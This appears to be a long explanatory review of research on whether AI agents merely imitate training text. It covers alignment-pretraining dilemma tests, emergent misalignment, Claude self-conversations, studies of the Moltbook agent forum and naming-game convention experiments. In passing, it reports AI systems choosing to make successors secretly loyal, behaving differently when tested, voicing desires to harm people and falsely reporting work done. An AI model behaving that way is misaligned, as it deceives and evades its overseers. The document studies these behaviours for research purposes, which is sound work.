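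The most direct test is to change the training text and see whether behaviour changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human intelligences, which made up about 9% of the text. The other two each learned from ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. These synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

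The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered the first set of dilemmas but not the second.

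| Training text | Dilemmas the documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because it shows results for dilemmas that the documents did not cover. For each dilemma in the first set, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind on similar scenarios, which comes close to teaching to the test. In the last column, documents about good behaviour still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general about how an AI assistant behaves.

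Documents about bad behaviour had no such effect. Even the 51% in the first column is about what a model would score by choosing at random. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm. It chose badly 22% of the time on the second set, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model. However, the filter removed most discussion of AI, not only portrayals of AI as a villain.

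The researchers then trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. When the prompt also described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose badly on 9% of the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also chose badly less often than the ordinary-text model. In a separate comparison, the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training and still got most of the benefit.

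The models were small, chose between two written options, and could not use tools. The researchers trained only one model per condition and did not use reward training on tasks. The experiment therefore shows that depictions of AI can shape how a model portrays an AI's behaviour, but not how much they shape what a current agent does over a long job.

Other researchers have produced similar effects with descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund's group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of it doing so. Hua's group trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only when someone is testing it, and the model then behaved as described. Articles about Moltbook could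 similarly teach later models how agents on a forum are supposed to behave.

The character also seems to matter when developers change the later training. In experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment, models trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples included a request for flawed code, even though the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character would sneak flaws into someone's program, while an obedient one would supply them on request.

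### Two Claude models left to talk

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had two copies of it talk to each other, with prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". According to Anthropic's system card, 90–100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Across 200 thirty-turn conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

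Even in automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, it reached the same state within fifty turns in about 13% of conversations. Alexander also quotes a case in which Anthropic had one agent run a vending machine and a second agent keep it on task. Employees sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers the best-known explanation. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be kind, open-minded and curious, and the resulting character was "kind of a hippie" that leans slightly towards spiritual subjects. The lean stays small in conversations with people, because they bring up other things, but when two Claudes talk, each reply leans a little further than the last. If, for illustration, each message were 10% more spiritual than the one before, the level would about double after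 seven turns and grow seventeenfold after thirty. This fits another of Anthropic's observations, that when the models could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but without reaching the blissful stage.

Imitation helps explain why the tendency starts where it does, before feedback makes it grow, since each model knew from the first message that it was talking to another AI. In one transcript, a model suggests discussing "our experiences as AI models" in the opening message.

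Results from later models make it hard to read the conversations as AI systems discovering something about themselves when people leave them alone. In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment with seven models, again with 200 conversations of thirty turns for each. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, while none did for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly dwindled into exchanges of single emoji. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, most often discussed uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop. If bliss were a sign of growing intelligence, more capable models should have shown more of it. How the conversations end seems to depend on the character that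 each round of training produces.

### Does an imitator lack ability?

None of this settles what an imitator can do. The classic argument that perfect conversation could come from something with no intelligence at all is due to the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Maudlin's look-up table is a version of it. Block's machine works as follows:

1. Programmers fix the length of the test, say one hour, and list every typed conversation that could fit into it.
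2. They keep only the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. When the judge types a first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and copies out the reply. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that starts with everything so far, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would pass any test of that length, but it only searches a list. Any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers who chose them. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

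Nobody could build Block's table, just as nobody could build Maudlin's. Even if a conversation had only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block anticipated this objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to behave in certain ways, and he was right that a counterexample possible only in principle is enough to refute a definition. But someone who wants to know what produces an actual agent's behaviour can still rule the table out.

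A similar calculation shows that LLMs can't simply be storing their training text. Each of Tice and colleagues' models occupies about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the 550 billion tokens it learned from would occupy 2,200 gigabytes at about four bytes each. A model can memorise some passages, but most of what it learns has to be regularities that apply to many texts.

Some of these regularities are superficial, such as which words go together in a horoscope. Others amount to a skill. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which should lead to 9,716. If the problem was not in its training data, a network can only get there reliably if it has learned some procedure for multiplying. To imitate the textbook well, it has to do arithmetic. Whether imitation requires ability therefore depends on what the model is imitating.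 A model needs writing ability to produce a convincing lament about lost memory, but it usually has to solve a new problem to produce a convincing solution to it.

### Real causes and real effects

Alexander's test for a Moltbook post is whether it has real causes and real effects, which can be checked without looking inside the model. Suppose an agent complains that it hates the cryptocurrency website its owner is making it build. To test for real causes, one would check whether it is building such a site, and whether it complains more when there are more bugs or when the owner keeps changing his mind. To test for real effects, one could let it choose its next job and see whether it avoids cryptocurrency. If an agent founds a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, one would check whether it stops working for its owner one day a week.

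He mainly argues that some pretending is the same as doing. If a model "pretends" to write a program, and the program compiles and does its job, then the model has written the program. He also imagines a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair who raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then, there would be little point in insisting that he is only playing. Shanahan and colleagues had made the same point about harm in 2023, noting that someone whom a chatbot has tricked into sending real money gets little comfort from learning that it was playing a role.

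The point holds only where the performance itself produces the result. A working program still works, and a correct translation is still correct, even if imitation produced them. A report about something else can be false however convincing it is. The agent that claimed to have spent weeks on architecture imitated a grateful colleague very well, but its claim was false. Most of the Moltbook posts that caught people's attention were reports or declarations of this kind, about suffering, faith or rebellion, and imitating such statements well does not make them true.

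Alexander applied his test to Moltbook after its first weekend and judged it "not too real yet". Agents founded movements but almost never continued them. Three had announced or joined a strike scheduled for a month later, which he doubted they could organise. He thought the few projects that lasted probably did so because of people or fixed prompts. He attributed the failure of the rest to a lack of endurance, because the model many agents used had a time horizon of about four hours on software tasks. He expected this to change, and METR's figure of at least 16 hours for a later model suggests it has, at least for software.

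Passing the test shows that an agent can produce results and not just talk about them, but its skill may still be narrow, because a working program might closely resemble many others in the training text.

### What training with reward adds

Developers no longer train agents only to imitate, which is the simplest reason to doubt that imitation is all current agents do. Text prediction scores a model against what a person actually wrote next, so correcting an author's mistake does not improve the score. janus notes that prediction aims at realism even where realistic people would be wrong. Training with reward scores an attempt by whether it worked, so it can favour a successful attempt even if no one has ever written anything like it.

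In the simulator account, janus argued that a text predictor has no reason to develop preferences about the consequences of its output, because nothing in its training acts on that output and evaluates what follows. Reward training does both, so although it need not give a model goals of its own, janus's argument no longer rules them out.

Reward can also create skill without any examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues cite the game-playing networks of Silver's group, which started from random settings, trained on no human games and became better than any person at chess and Go. The case of LLMs is less clear, because their reward training starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text. Many developers believe that reward training mostly draws out abilities the network already had. For example, a model trained on both good and bad code can write good code, but learning to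 predict text doesn't make it favour good code over bad.

Even if those developers are right, agents gain a great deal in practice. If a model that merely imitates programmers gets each step of a forty-step repair job right 80% of the time, and one error ruins the job, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about two times in three. Both models may be able to do every step in some sense, but an employer could use only the second. Real agents can correct some of their errors, so the true difference is probably smaller.

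No program can check whether a post about lost memory is sincere, and there is no sign that anyone has trained agents on it. Imitation and the trained persona therefore explain the post well, but they are a poor explanation of how the same agent got difficult software to run.

The evidence is mixed on whether reward-trained skills can go far beyond the training text. In one study cited by Marks and colleagues, Donoway's group trained small models on hard chess puzzles, and the models appeared to gain new abilities. In another, Guo's group found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. Neither study tested the largest current agents on long tasks. If Guo's result holds for them, further training could make agents excellent at most office work but leave them slow to learn things that people have seldom written about. The learning definition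 of AGI requires the ability to learn such things.

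## What caused the behaviour seen on Moltbook?

Imitation can explain a post on Moltbook only if a model wrote it. In the forum's first week, people could post under agents' names, and some of the most widely shared posts attributed to Moltbook had never been on the site. Studies disagree about whether the agents influenced one another, as members of a society do.

### Who wrote the posts?

The roughly 17,000 owners that Wiz found had registered 1.5 million agents, about 88 each, but most of those agents never did anything. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 that posted or commented at least once in the site's first eight months, so the ratio mainly shows how easy it was to register an agent. The ratio still matters for counting independent cases, because if one owner runs eighty agents from the same persona file, their eighty posts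 about consciousness are not much better evidence than one.

The open database is a bigger problem because it let outsiders pose as any agent. Anyone could read it without a password, and it held the keys agents used to identify themselves to the site. The operators shut the site down at the end of January and reset every key, but nobody can be sure who wrote any particular post from before then. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026), the Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". The exposure shows that people could have impersonated agents, but not how often they did.

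Some famous posts were faked or tied to human marketing, so they are not evidence of how agents behave. Platformer reported that the screenshots that prompted Karpathy's "takeoff-adjacent" remark were fake. Harlan Stewart traced several other viral screenshots either to accounts that people were using for marketing or to posts that did not exist on the site.

The screenshots were also very unlike most of the site's content. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected about a million posts from the first month and found that 57% were lines of code for minting a cryptocurrency-style token. On 9 February, the share was 96%. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 0.8% of posts, and that these posts held about half of all the comments in their dataset.

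Ning Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script. That is plausible, but the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li acknowledges that this is evidence against a single operator.

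### Looking for people in the timing of posts

Li's study is the most ambitious attempt to separate agents that ran on their own from agents that people were prompting. The idea is simple. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever he or she feels like it. Li therefore measured how uneven each agent's posting was, using the coefficient of variation:

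coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Take two invented agents that each post six times in 20 hours:

| Agent | Gaps between posts, in hours | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 18 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.75 |

Agents A and B post equally often, but A's posts look as if a timer triggered them, while B's look as if someone played with an agent for two hours and came back the next day. Li counts a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

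The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 had made the five posts Li required. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between. Li then used keyword searches to find the first post on each of six themes that had made news, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
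|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
| "My human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

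No theme began with a clearly regular agent, and Li concludes that the stories that went viral were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

The most convincing finding is about "my human", the phrase agents used for their owners. Moltbook gave every agent an instruction file suggesting that they "share something you helped your human with today". About 17% of posts before the shutdown used "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister. The finding rests on the match between the wording of the file and the posts, so it doesn't depend on timing.

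### Does the timing method work?

The headline result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six first authors, because the other two had posted too little. Regular agents were so rare that four authors picked at random from all those Li could classify would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including none. The absence of a regular agent among the four first authors is therefore almost no evidence of anything.

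The keywords are also very broad. "Existence" and "awareness" count as talk of consciousness, and "humans are" counts as hostility to humans. Li traces the consciousness theme to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li also says that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, shows signs of human creative writing. But current models can easily write a joke like this.

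A larger problem is that agents running on their own may post irregularly. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts each time with probability *p*, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of 0.71 and falls in the unclear group. To count as regular, an agent must post on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posted a lot on some days and very little on others could easily exceed 1.0 without human intervention.

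Zerhoudi and colleagues found this combination of irregular timing and obvious automation among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, yet the agents typically acted every few minutes or faster. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a person acting by hand. These results show that uneven timing can come from software that works in bursts. The figures are not directly comparable with Li's, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li counted only posts.

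Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction. An owner who writes "start a religion" in the persona file and then leaves the agent alone will get religious posts on a regular schedule.

Li hoped to confirm the method by comparing it with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and throwaway owner accounts. In the abstract of the 7 February version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li wrote that the timing signal "converges" with these signs, but the associations were weak. For example, 18% of the agents with the most regular timing had owners with no followers on X, compared with 29% of those with the most irregular timing. The 12 February version used more data, required more posts per agent and ignored comments when measuring timing. In that version, neither content nor ownership had a statistically significant association with timing.

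Li presents this independence as informative, since an owner could schedule advertisements regularly or prompt a philosophical post on a whim. That's possible, but it means that the other signals no longer support the timing method. Li acknowledges this, as well as having no posts known to come from people or from agents to check the method against.

The argument then depends on the shutdown, after which every agent needed its owner to enter a new key. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this to show that agents with attentive human operators returned first. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li contradicts this by attributing a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart to timer-driven agents coming back before human operators did. The comparison figure also seems to be out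 of date. Li classed 36.8% of agents as irregular in the earlier version of the paper but 54.8% in the later one, so the real difference may be much smaller.

The dates of the shutdown are also inconsistent. Ning Li says it lasted 44 hours, but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 164,000 interactions on 2 February, when the site was offline according to Ning Li's dates. (The paper's first author is Ming Li, not Ning Li.) A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit both the 44-hour figure and these interactions. In that case, the "first six hours" that Ning Li examined began a day after agents had started to return.

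The shutdown could even have produced the result by itself. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, except for a 44-hour gap while the site was down. With ten normal gaps and one long one, its coefficient would be 1.5, so the method would class it as irregular despite its exact schedule. Agents that returned promptly were especially likely to have such a gap in their records. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

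Li's conclusion may still be true, and people certainly wrote or prompted some of what went viral. But the timing evidence can't establish that people were behind most of it. A figure such as "54.8% human-influenced" is best read as the share of frequent posters whose posts were unevenly timed. Li also published after less than three weeks' work and warned that errors might remain.

### Where a theme starts and why it spreads

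Even if Li is right that a person prompted the first post about consciousness, the 14,783 posts and comments that matched Li's keywords for that theme still need explaining. Other people might have seen that the subject was popular and prompted their own agents to write about it. Agents might have read the early posts and copied them. Or each agent might have arrived at the subject separately, because its training text and the site's instructions made it likely.

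Li notes that 88% of this material was new posts rather than replies, and takes this as a sign that people were injecting the theme from outside. The pattern fits the last explanation just as well, because agents that start from the same instructions can choose the same topic without talking to one another.

Li treats the falls after the shutdown as evidence that the themes needed people to keep them going, but this evidence is inconclusive. "My human" fell further than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of the site's automatic suggestions. Many new agents also joined after the restart, and the proportion of advertising rose. Either change would reduce the share of posts on the early themes.

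Only copying would count as social influence between agents. To detect it, researchers have to show that what an agent reads or experiences on the forum changes its later behaviour.

### Did agents learn from votes?

On a forum of people, writers notice which of their posts go down well and write more like them. Ming Li and colleagues tested whether agents do the same, using 290,251 posts up to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Then, for each agent, they did the following:

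1. They took ten consecutive posts and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
2. They measured how far the ten posts were, on average, from each of these two groups.
3. They repeated the measurement for the agent's next ten posts, to see whether it had moved towards its successes and away from its failures.
4. They shuffled the scores at random and did it all again, to see how much movement chance alone would produce.

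For example, if the distance to the successful posts fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and the distance to the failures rose from 0.40 to 0.42, the agent would score 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The actual scores centred on zero and looked almost the same as the shuffled ones, so on average, agents did not write more like their popular posts.

Feng and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, and about 35% among agents in the middle of the karma ranking.

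These studies measure different things, since an agent could post more after a success without changing what it writes. But Feng and colleagues' result also lacks a comparison with chance. If an agent has *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share of its posts that come after the most popular one is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. The agents in the middle of the ranking therefore did roughly what chance predicts for agents with few posts.

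The 60% at the top is higher than chance alone would give, but it could arise without agents responding to votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked in early February and then collapsed. Posts from the busy period had more potential voters, so an agent's most popular post would tend to come before most of its other posts. Votes may also have influenced the owners, who could have seen a post succeed and told their agents to write more.

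Feng and colleagues also report that, after their most popular post, 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to the description in their public profile. They interpret this as rewards leading agents away from their personas. However, similarity was falling over time anyway, and the flood of token-minting lines on 9 February came partway through their data. If those lines stayed in this comparison, they could account for much of the drift, because minting code doesn't resemble any agent's profile. Ming Li and colleagues' data end the day before the flood and exclude any post repeated more than 1,000 times.

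Ming Li and colleagues have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether agents learn from votes what to write, because they compared their result with chance. But their test only included agents that had made at least twenty posts in under two weeks, so the sample leans towards heavy automated posters, which may be the least likely to adapt.

### Did agents influence one another?

Ming Li and colleagues ran a similar test on conversation. They compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the twenty it wrote after, to see whether the later ones were more similar to the post it had commented on. Similarity to that post increased no more than similarity to posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This is roughly what we would expect, because a discussion can affect an agent's later posts only through its memory files or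 session transcript.

Within a single discussion, an agent's prompt includes other agents' words, which can affect its reply immediately. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile under posts openly hostile to another agent, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Some of the difference may arise because certain subjects attract hostility whoever raises them. Still, a text predictor should be more likely to produce an insult when its prompt contains one. The two studies suggest that agents affect each other's next reply but not, as far as anyone has measured, their later behaviour.

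The strongest evidence of something like a community is how agents reacted to the token-minting posts. The posts appeared in 47 of the 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts about the flood in such communities, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs" (blocks of machine-readable code). These complaints had a real cause, in Scott Alexander's sense, because the feed was full of minting code.

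Feng and colleagues go too far in describing this as agents enforcing norms, since they do not show that anyone stopped minting because of a complaint, and there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts. Complaining about spam is also one of the most common things people do on forums, so an agent imitating them would do it too. The complaints do show that some agents, or the people prompting them, noticed what was happening on the site and described it accurately.

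Several studies found that conversations on Moltbook were shallow. When one agent commented on another's post, the other rarely commented in return. Ning Li puts the rate at 1.1%, Feng and colleagues at 2.9% and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%. Li's figure is probably too low because the sample covered only 11.6% of comments and would have missed many replies. But even the highest figure is far below the 20% or more that these studies cite for people. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

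Other findings conflict because the studies used different samples. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of discussions, while De Marzo and colleagues report 13.2%. De Marzo and colleagues included only discussions with at least 25 comments. The median discussion in the other sample had two commenters, so its comments had little chance of receiving a reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software also missed some nested comments.

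Their claim that comments share "essentially no vocabulary" with the posts above them needs more caution. They measure the words that a comment and a post have in common as a share of all the different words in the two combined, and report 3.2% in one passage and 0.69% in another. This share is nearly always low when a short comment answers a long post. If a comment has 20 different words, the post has 100, and four are in both, the overlap is 4/116, or 3.4%, although a fifth of the comment's words also appear in the post. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which is better evidence that many comments were automatic.

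The agents don't seem to have developed a shared memory of their community either. Ming Li and colleagues posted 45 requests for recommendations of notable users or posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those received comments naming a user or post, and only one received valid references. The 30 requests without comments are not surprising, since about 60% of posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had none. The invalid references are stronger evidence, because a regular on a human forum can usually name somebody who posts there.

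### Why the statistics look human

De Marzo and colleagues have by far the largest dataset, with 4.2 million posts up to early October, and they emphasise how much Moltbook resembles human forums. A few posts attract enormous numbers of comments while most attract hardly any, and the sizes of communities are similarly uneven. The rate of new comments on a post is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post gets them about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Researchers had found the same decline on Twitter.

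This concerns where comments go, not what they say, so it is consistent with the finding that agents barely influence one another's writing. It also takes very little intelligence to produce. Suppose a forum has two equally good posts with one comment each, and every new comment goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the comments it already has. After 100 more comments, one post will have received at least 90 of them about one time in five. If each comment chose a post by coin toss, this would practically never happen. The only difference is that new comments tend to go where there are already more comments, and a website produces the same tendency in its users by putting popular posts at the top of the page.

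Like Reddit, Moltbook can rank posts by score. De Marzo and colleagues treat the shared design as an advantage because it lets them compare agents with people on similar sites. But the design is also a likely reason that agents and people behave similarly. Attention to old posts will fade as new ones push them down the page, whether the readers are people, agents or simple scripts. De Marzo and colleagues point out that such patterns also appear in biological networks and financial markets. The patterns are therefore poor evidence that agents have anything like human minds.

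Some of the early resemblance also faded. During the launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law, a pattern researchers often look for in social systems. Over eight months, a different curve fitted the data better.

One lasting difference from human behaviour is that upvotes on Moltbook don't keep pace with comments. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow with discussion size to the power of 0.79. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents commented more than they voted because the site's checklist drove them to comment but not to vote. This can't fully explain the difference. If agents were simply less inclined to vote, De Marzo and colleagues explain, upvotes would be lower in discussions of every size but would still grow in proportion to comments. They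 ruled out several other explanations, including downvotes and the popularity of authors, and leave the cause open.

### How much came from the site's instructions?

Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes in what the site told agents to do, then looked for changes in behaviour at those times. Limits the site could enforce, such as a cap on how often an agent may post, had immediate effects. General advice such as "upvote good posts" or "stay on topic" had little effect until the operators made it an explicit step in the checklist.

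The agents' response to the checklist reveals more about them than the effect of the posting cap does. The cap works on any user, including a person, because the server rejects the extra posts. By contrast, the agents could have followed the checklist's advice when it appeared elsewhere in the instructions, but mostly didn't.

The site's big swings in activity are harder to attribute to the instructions, as Zerhoudi and colleagues do. They link the surge in comments between 4 and 6 February to one of the changes, and the operators did make check-ins more frequent on 5 February. But Ning Li's four accounts flooded the site that same day, and two of them wrote about 18% of all the comments in Ming Li and colleagues' data. The datasets also disagree on the size of the surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on the busiest day, while Ming Li and colleagues recorded at most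 438,000 interactions in a day.

The surge in posts on 11 and 12 February could also be explained by the token-minting craze, which had just begun and gave agents, or their owners, a reason to post that was unrelated to the site's instructions. The fall in posting after the operators rewrote the checklist in March is clearer evidence that the instructions affected behaviour, although the follow-up was short, because the new wording directly targeted routine posting.

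Owners' instructions are harder to study because they are private. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their public profiles and found that only 5.8% were clearly related, when 5% would be expected by chance. This doesn't show that personas have no effect, because the public profile is not the persona file, which had large effects in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Someone who sees only the forum can therefore miss a cause that is obvious to someone who can read and edit the agent's files.

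## What do controlled experiments with groups of agents show?

In a controlled experiment, researchers write the agents' files themselves, so they can separate what they put in from what the agents added. The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, O'Brien and colleagues ran a simulated town of 25 agents. They wrote each agent a short biography and gave one of them, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents then spread the news through unscripted conversations. Over two simulated days, the number who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up.

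In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran up to a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs that nobody had assigned. They also voted on taxes and spread a religion, but Altera had written the tax law and the voting procedure, and had prompted the first priests to win converts. The religion was Pastafarianism, a famous internet parody that would have been in any LLM's training data. The experiment can show how a doctrine spreads among agents, but not that agents would invent one.

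Simulated towns have so many parts that it is hard to tell which ones produced a result. A much simpler experiment has led to a more precise argument.

### The naming game

Groups of people often settle on a shared name for something without anyone choosing it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of LLM agents would do the same. Their experiment, which Science Advances published in 2025, works as follows:

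1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Its prompt lists the letters in a new random order every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's record, which holds its last five games, and picks another pair.

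Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points in a game with one other player. The prompt never mentions a group, so no agent has a reason to aim for agreement across the population.

Each population ran on a single model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To see how agents decide, the researchers also gave Llama-3.1 a choice of only two letters, Q and M, and measured which one it chose when given different records.

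| The agent's record so far | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Played Q, partner played M | 95% |
| Played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Both played M | 99% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

Suppose A plays Q and its partner B plays M, while C and D, the other pair, both play M. A and B lose 50 points each, and C and D gain 100 each. If A then meets C, A will probably play M, because its last partner did, and C will almost certainly repeat M, so they match about 94% of the time. B has just seen a Q, so it will play Q, and if it meets D, it will almost certainly fail to match again. After a second failure, B goes back to M 85% of the time.

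If every agent always copied its last partner's letter, the population would never converge. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, the two swap letters, so the number of agents about to play each letter stays the same. The agents in the experiment converge because they depart from this rule, and by their third game they are also responding to older results.

The last two records in the table are identical except that the letters are swapped. If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages would add up to 100%, but they add up to 140%. Llama-3.1 therefore favours M after a mixed record, although it had almost no preference at the start. As more agents play M, more of them succeed with it, and this preference grows.

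With ten letters to choose from, all four models reached agreement. Three did so within about fifteen rounds, and Llama-2 took longer. Each round had enough pairings for every agent to play once or twice. Populations of 200 Llama-3 agents also converged. In the two-letter version, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference in its first game, but across 40 runs each ended up favouring one letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

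The researchers then started with populations that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always played the other one. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was being replaced. Some Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

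### Had the models seen the game before?

Quadir made the strong claim that agents in groups "do not just follow scripts or repeat patterns" in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a press release from the lead author's university.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the experiment cannot rule out contamination from training data. Scientists have written about such games for decades, and the models have probably trained on that work. An agent might therefore coordinate by matching the game to descriptions in its training data and reproducing the expected outcome.

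To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to fourteen LLMs, ten times each. They asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would converge "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. The models were worse at predicting the convergence, though many could do that too.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which would make repetition trivial. But the published prompt lists every available letter in every game. Llama-3.1 also switched to another letter about 1% of the time after a success with M, so it could still choose other letters.

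In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) oddly defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game, but their answer on contamination is better. They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every response was one opponent. The models' predictions of convergence were therefore about agreement between two players. In a population, players who kept using their first successful letter would prevent general agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters.

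The reply also argues, less convincingly, that a model following a memorised script would have ignored the committed minorities. The training text surely includes the advice to match one's partner, and an agent following only that advice will change letters when its partners do.

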